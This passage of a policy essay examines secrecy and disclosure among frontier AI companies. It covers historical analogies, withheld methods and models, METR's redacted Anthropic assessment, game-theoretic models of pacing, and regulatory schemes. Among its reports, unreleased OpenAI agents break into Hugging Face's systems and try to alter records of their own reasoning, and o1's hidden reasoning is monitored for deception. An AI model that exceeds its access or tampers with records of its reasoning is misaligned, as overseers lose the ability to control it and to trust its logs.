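- If the leader discloses a result of 0.9, the follower moves up to 0.5 and stays in the race.

In Gill's model, a leader may announce a fairly good result and hide an excellent one. This happens when competition in the market is weak and development costs are moderate. If costs are low, an announcement can't deter anyone, so the leader keeps quiet. If competition is strong and costs are moderate, the follower assumes that a silent leader is continuing, so an announcement adds nothing.

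An AI company that says little about a project may have abandoned it or done unusually well, so outsiders should be careful about what they infer from silence. Developers that have already invested billions of dollars are unlikely to quit after one announcement by a rival, so the largest companies probably have little reason to announce progress to deter each other. They may have more reason to do so to deter start-ups that are still deciding whether to train large models at all.

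The audience for an announcement often includes people outside the race:

- **Customers** may wait for a product if they know that it is coming. Gill cites a study of 123 important software products from 1985 to 1995, in which firms announced 60% at least six months before launch. OpenAI showed its o3 model in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it.
- **Investors** want evidence that a company's research is going well. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983) showed that a firm may accept some help to its rivals as the price of convincing them.
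- **Staff** want recognition. Apple was known for secrecy, but in December 2016 its head of AI research told a conference that its researchers could start to publish, after years in which the ban had made it harder to recruit academics.

Governments face a similar choice with weapons. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, writes that a state may conceal a weapon to delay its adversary's response, or reveal it so that the adversary spends money on defences against something it only partly understands.

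### What rivals can infer from secrecy

Hiding a project can reveal that it exists. In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing on nuclear fission. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked in a university library for reactions to his discovery that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet programme. Soviet spies were also reporting work on a bomb.

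The physicists had more success in hiding a particular fact. In 1940 Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and they kept the result secret. Nobody could have learned it from a gap in the journals. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite the following year and concluded that it would not work, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied on scarce heavy water from Norway instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since pure graphite was also expensive.

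Secrecy about a method also fails if a rival finds it independently. After IBM's 1986 superconductivity breakthrough, laboratories around the world looked for materials that worked at higher temperatures. In early 1987 Paul Chu of the University of Houston, working with Maw-Kuen Wu in Alabama, found one that could be cooled with only cheap liquid nitrogen. In February Chu announced the temperature at which it worked, but he would not say what the material was until a journal had published the details.

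Chu's manuscript gave the symbol for ytterbium, Yb, instead of yttrium, Y. Chu corrected this shortly before publication and said that it was a typing mistake, though many physicists suspected a trick to protect his discovery from leaks. Rumours about ytterbium had reached other laboratories by then, and some had tried it. But the error could mislead only people who were copying Chu. A group in Beijing had found the yttrium material independently, and it made the ingredients public in late February, days before Chu's paper appeared.

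AI companies face both problems. Researchers notice when a company's scientists stop writing about a topic, and several companies usually work on the same idea at once. Rivals also have to infer less than Flerov did, because they can see the finished product and often use it.

### GPT-4, o1 and Google DeepMind's papers

Companies that keep AI methods secret usually cite both safety and competition. The two motives often lead to the same decision, so a company's stated reasons don't show which one matters more. Its behaviour is more informative when the motives would lead to different decisions.

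OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave the model's test scores but left out its size, training data and training method. Three years earlier, OpenAI had described the design and training data of GPT-3 in some detail. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change. His answer is unusually good evidence of OpenAI's motives, because emphasizing safety would have made the company look better.

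OpenAI gave a more specific safety argument for hiding o1's reasoning, alongside the competitive one. It hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs of deception, which works only if the model reasons freely. It therefore did not want to train the reasoning to be polite or to follow company rules, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text. It also warned some users that they could lose access for trying to make the model reveal its reasoning.

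Once DeepSeek's R1 showed its full reasoning to everyone, OpenAI had less of a competitive advantage to protect by hiding its own models' reasoning, but the safety argument about monitoring was as strong as before. Within days, Altman promised to show more of the reasoning, so OpenAI seems to have hidden that part more for competitive reasons than for safety. OpenAI continued to show an edited version instead of the full text, and the safety argument may explain what it still hid.

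Google changed its policy on research papers more gradually. Citing interviews with current and former staff, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to review papers more strictly and to hold back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing its 2017 transformer research today, on which OpenAI built ChatGPT.

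A six-month delay makes more sense for commercial reasons than for safety. A method that is dangerous today will usually still be dangerous in six months, but it will be worth less to competitors, since Chinese developers have been about seven months behind American ones on average. One employee also told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. If this is accurate, publication would have embarrassed Google without helping anyone copy Gemini. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind said that it does not block papers about security flaws, and that it gives the affected companies time to fix the flaws before publication.

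### Anthropic's redactions

In 2026 Anthropic let the non-profit METR, an outside evaluator, see many of its secrets but not publish them. METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

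Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of what was holding its research back.

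Competitors could plausibly use such details. If Anthropic had found that a particular kind of experiment limited its progress, for example, a rival could move staff and computing power to that problem before running into it. Anthropic's reason also fits both motives, since neither a company that thinks AI is advancing too fast nor one that simply wants to stay ahead would want to speed up its competitors.

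Two other decisions are harder to explain by the need to protect methods. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Competitors might learn something about Anthropic's strategy from the split, but a rough percentage would hardly help them build a better model. The public would have learned what share of its computing power Anthropic devotes to safety.

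The other decision concerns Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

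The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out its uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered because a doubling is one of the points at which Anthropic's policy calls for more caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A competitor might have learned a little from the higher figure about how much AI can speed up AI research, but it could have learned most of that from the public version.

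Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, then asked Anthropic for the complete METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the redacted information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeating that it could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

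In a reply the same day, Byrne (2026) wrote that this reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". He asked for a confidential copy of the report by 11 December. Members of Parliament don't build AI models, so showing them the report would help competitors only if somebody leaked it. Even if each of 11 readers had only a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 20%. But a company can reduce this risk, for example by letting members read the report in a secure room. If Anthropic refuses that too, protecting secrets from rivals will be a less convincing explanation for its decision.

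### Keeping models inside the company

In late November 2026, the debate moved from methods to models. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. These sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some proposed keeping the most advanced models for internal use only, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

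Withholding a model looks like better evidence of concern for safety than withholding a method. A company loses almost nothing by hiding its training data, but if it refuses to sell its best product, it gives up revenue while its competitors continue to earn it. Because of that lost revenue, many of the employees feared that executives would choose profits and release the models anyway.

However, a company can benefit a great deal from an AI model that it doesn't sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a company's internal models become visible, and start to produce profits and risks, only after a deployment lag. If METR is right that AI is causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic, internal models are already producing benefits before release. Suppose an unreleased model makes a company's research 50% faster. After six months, the company has made nine months of progress,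 and competitors have had no chance to test or distil the model. A company could therefore keep a model internal for purely competitive reasons, particularly if it has too little computing power to serve many customers.

Models also pose risks before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

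Withholding access protects the public better from misuse than from a model that acts against its developer's wishes. If the company also hides that the model exists, outsiders can't check its precautions or prepare for the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that racing encourages states to be secretive, and that secrecy makes it harder to debate the risks in public.

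So far, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has completely hidden its strongest models. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they had produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. The problem, which concerns prime numbers, had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Such announcements can impress investors, customers and potential recruits without giving anyone access to the model, but competitors also learn from them what the model can do.

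## Would revealing unreleased progress make the race safer?

A company that keeps a strong model to itself can surprise its competitors later. One way to prevent such surprises is to make companies reveal their progress before they release anything. In the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled, this openness often makes disaster more likely, but the teams can't use what they learn to slow down together, as real companies might.

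The economists Drew Fudenberg, who also worked on the patent-race models of the 1980s, and Andrew Koh studied this possibility in two papers from 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September), firms learn late how far a rival has advanced. In *Racing to Ruin* (July), they learn late that a rival has stopped.

### A race with a safety threshold

In the September model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so racing for three time units adds 3. Safety research raises a safety threshold, the highest capability anyone can use without risk, at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the chance of this disaster per unit of time.

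Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Both may therefore prefer pacing, meaning that they advance together at speed g and stay on the threshold. But each would also like to race while the other paces.

If firms can see each other's progress at once, the threat of a race can stop them from cheating, because a rival would speed up immediately and the cheat would gain no lead. Now suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys its model, after a lag of L time units. A firm can then race unseen and build a lead of L × (1 − g), which is 1 when L is 2 and g is 0.5. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it can't go faster than the cheat, so it never closes the gap.

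Whether pacing can survive depends on the hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With a constant hazard, there are three cases:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, pacing fails at every lag, because racing pays better even if the rival races too.
- **From there up to (1 − g)α**, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than some limit.
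- **At (1 − g)α or above**, pacing can last at any lag, because a firm would rather stay on the threshold even if its rival never reacted to cheating.

In all three cases, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing its plan alone. Revealing progress can therefore make pacing possible but can't guarantee it.

### How much secrecy can pacing survive?

Suppose that α is 0.4, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5. One unit of a firm's own progress then raises its profit by about 49%, and one unit of its rival's progress lowers it by about 26%. The discount rate is 0.2, so profit one time unit from now counts about 18% less than profit today. The cases divide at hazards of 0.05 and 0.20.

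If both firms pace, each expects profits worth 1/(0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1), or 6.67 times its current profit per time unit. A firm that races secretly until its rival notices, and openly after that, expects

1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b)

where a is the hazard minus 0.05 and b is the hazard plus 0.10. At a hazard of 0.10 this comes to 20 − 15e^(−0.05L), which passes 6.67 when the lag reaches about 2.4.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race from the start | Secret racing, lag of 1 | Secret racing, lag of 3 | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
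|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 6.67 | 6.25 | 7.18 | 9.02 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 5.00 | 5.73 | 7.09 | 2.4 |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 5.56 | 5.9 |

The lower the hazard, the less secrecy pacing can withstand. Pacing is worth the same in every row because it avoids the risk entirely. At a hazard of 0.06, an open race is worth almost as much as pacing, so the threat of one does little to deter cheating, and a short head start is enough to make cheating profitable. At 0.15, an open race would cost each firm 40% of its expected profits, and a disaster would probably soon end a cheating firm's lead.

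If the time unit is a year, the longest tolerable lags are about five months, just over two years and almost six years. OpenAI's seven-month wait before releasing GPT-4 would be too long in the first row but not in the others. These numbers only illustrate the model, since nobody knows the real hazard or how much profit a lead brings.

Firms decide whether to race based on their own view of the danger. If managers believe the hazard is 0.03 when it is really 0.15, they will race no matter how much they know about each other. They also consider only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account.

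Faster safety research can do more than faster disclosure. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 at a hazard of 0.06, the longest tolerable lag grows from 0.4 to 8.1, because a firm that paces gives up much less growth and a secret racer gains a smaller lead in the same time.

The example also assumes that the firms start on the threshold. If they are already above it, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. In the model without a lag, at a hazard of 0.10, two firms that are level prefer pausing to racing only if the pause lasts less than about 2.3 time units. Disclosure therefore helps less if capabilities are already far ahead of safety.

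### When faster detection backfires

In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms races at full speed until it permanently stops. Only racing causes risk, so once both have stopped they can keep earning safely. A firm notices only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During that delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues.

Slow detection can keep such a race going until disaster. In the paper's main example, the hazard is 1, or a 63% chance of disaster in each time unit. If firms take more than 15 time units on average to notice that a rival has stopped, a firm never gains by stopping first against a rival that races until it notices. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, but so is stopping together. With faster detection, both firms always stop eventually.

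This changes if each firm fears that its rival might never stop under any circumstances. Suppose that each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8%:

| Average time to notice a stop | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 time units | Willing firms may stop at once, or both firms may race until disaster |
| 0.56 to 2.3 time units | Both firms race until disaster |
| Under 0.56 time units | Stopping first can pay, and willing firms may stop at once |

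When firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, waiting for proof means racing on in great danger, so a firm may prefer to stop on the agreed date and hope its rival does the same. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. If news is faster still, a firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival will soon follow. But even with instant detection, the probability that two willing firms race forever could be as high as 30%.

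The warning holds, but only in a narrow range of cases. By the paper's formulas, faster detection eliminates early stopping in this example only if firms put the chance of a willing rival between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection never rules out early stopping. The heads of some AI companies claim to be willing. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Competitors may put little weight on such statements because they are easy to make.

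The two papers also concern different information. To sustain pacing, a company has to know how far its rival has advanced, while trusting a pause requires knowing that the rival has really stopped, which a published benchmark score can't show.

### What disclosure could give away

In both papers, firms already know that progress is possible and learn nothing technical from each other. An AI company that reveals an unreleased model may tell its competitors much more.

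Revealing progress may show outsiders that a goal is feasible and so draw in new competitors. This can't happen in the September model because it has only two firms. If two leading companies reveal a new training method, they may find it easier to agree on a pace, but a third company that had doubted the method may then join the race without agreeing to any pace.

Disclosure may also show a leader that its rival is close, which gives the leader a reason to cut testing if the two have no agreement on pace. The same news could help companies that have agreed on a pace, since each can see that the other hasn't pulled ahead. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on whether companies agree on a pace before or after they start reporting their progress.

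The third risk is that a report passes on methods. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's assessment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues that sharing methods could slow a race if the sharing were complete. In the paper's illustrative scenario, three laboratories advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common limit on research that maximises their joint gains, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%.

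Gan finds that if every laboratory published every finding immediately, they would slow to the same pace even without a limit. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and each would bear all the extra danger that its research created. But in practice laboratories publish late and incompletely, and their findings also reach foreign competitors. A company that shares its findings six months late can still win the prize. Gan's model also assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate, so it can't show whether investors would keep funding research that competitors receive free.

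### Confidential, partial or delayed reports

Companies could avoid some of these problems by reporting in confidence to a government or an outside evaluator. Competitors wouldn't learn their methods, and anyone who doubted a new approach wouldn't learn that it works. But confidential reports wouldn't shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the rival still wouldn't learn of the progress. A regulator could solve this by collecting reports from every company and announcing only whether any of them had exceeded an agreed pace.

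That announcement would have to be very reliable. In the middle case of the September model, firms keep to the pace because any departure starts a permanent race, so a false alarm could end an agreement that everyone was keeping. Suppose a regulator checks every three months, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a violation. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. If the regulator waits for two bad results in a row, the chance falls below 3%, but a firm that really is cheating can continue for three more months.

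A partial report could give a company's pace or test scores and leave out how it achieved them. METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to this, but its estimate was too uncertain to show whether the company was keeping to an agreed limit of, say, 1.5 times its earlier pace. Competitors could also still learn from test scores what is feasible. A statement that a company is within the agreed pace reveals less, but only an outsider with good access can make it credible.

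Delaying reports protects methods while they are most valuable, but the delay counts towards the lag. If the time unit in the worked example is a year, a six-month delay is too long at a hazard of 0.06 but harmless at 0.10 or 0.15. Different kinds of information don't need the same delay, so a company could report its pace at once and publish its methods much later or never. This would keep most of the benefit for pacing without helping competitors copy its work.

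### Laws and government agreements

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers some of what companies do with unreleased models. Large developers must publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. They cover risk rather than progress, so a company could double its speed of research and report only that it still considers the risk low.

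Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their most capable models, normally by the time they put it on the market. The Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a certain amount of training computation, so officials may hear of a large model before it is finished. The main gap is that a company may never have to write a safety report on a model it keeps for its own research, because the report depends on a market launch.

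The US government relies on companies to give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a system for officials to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. If a company uses a model internally for seven months before releasing it, officials with one month's access will first see it six months after the company started using it.

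The rules of this vetting system were themselves confidential. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A government may have good reasons to keep a company's results secret, but those reasons hardly apply to the general rules. If competitors don't know what a company must report, they can't infer anything when officials raise no objection.

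On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats.
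- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

The first layer covers models in training, so the accord applies to unreleased models too. But the reports go to the company's own board. Gan points out that the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord therefore doesn't slow the race. Even if the accord led every laboratory to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories would also put more into capabilities research.

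The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use these meetings to agree on a pace, although Gan notes that the meetings may raise concerns under competition law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Congress could require some disclosure. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, has sections on frontier AI transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection.

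### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with staff-like access, can see a model long before its release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* ends by suggesting that companies could use one, such as METR, to commit to revealing internal progress.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Unlike these AI companies, a bank can't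 end the arrangement.

Inside access matters for safety as well as for pacing because unreleased models can do harm. The Hugging Face break-in showed this, contrary to the September model's assumption. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI says that internal models often run without safeguards and "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He also thinks that the evaluations companies publish may not reflect how they use the models. An evaluator who tests only the released version would miss such problems.

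However, an evaluator with access may still not understand what happened. Gioino reports that the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to alter records of their own reasoning, and that Chan called the AI tools investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". An evaluator who relies on a company's logs could therefore miss something the company missed too.

To see how these arrangements affect the lag, suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January, uses it internally and releases it on 1 August. It takes part in all the voluntary schemes but announces nothing itself.

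| Arrangement | Who could learn about the model before release | When competitors would learn |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California officials, by about April, if they receive quarterly summaries | At release |
| EU code and AI Act | EU officials, possibly before January | At release |
| US government vetting | Federal officials, from about July | At release |
| White House Accord | The company's auditors and board, at any time | At release |
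| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, from January or earlier | When the evaluators publish, subject to redactions and delays |

Officials and evaluators could prepare months earlier, and hospitals, banks and software companies could also have more time if anyone warned them. But competitors would still face the full seven-month lag under four of the five arrangements. Only embedded evaluators could shorten it, and the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI give neither company any information about Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

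METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unusually well placed to tell each company whether the other is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how either builds its models. It would need permission from both companies, a more precise measure of progress than the one it used at Anthropic, and a pace that both had agreed to.
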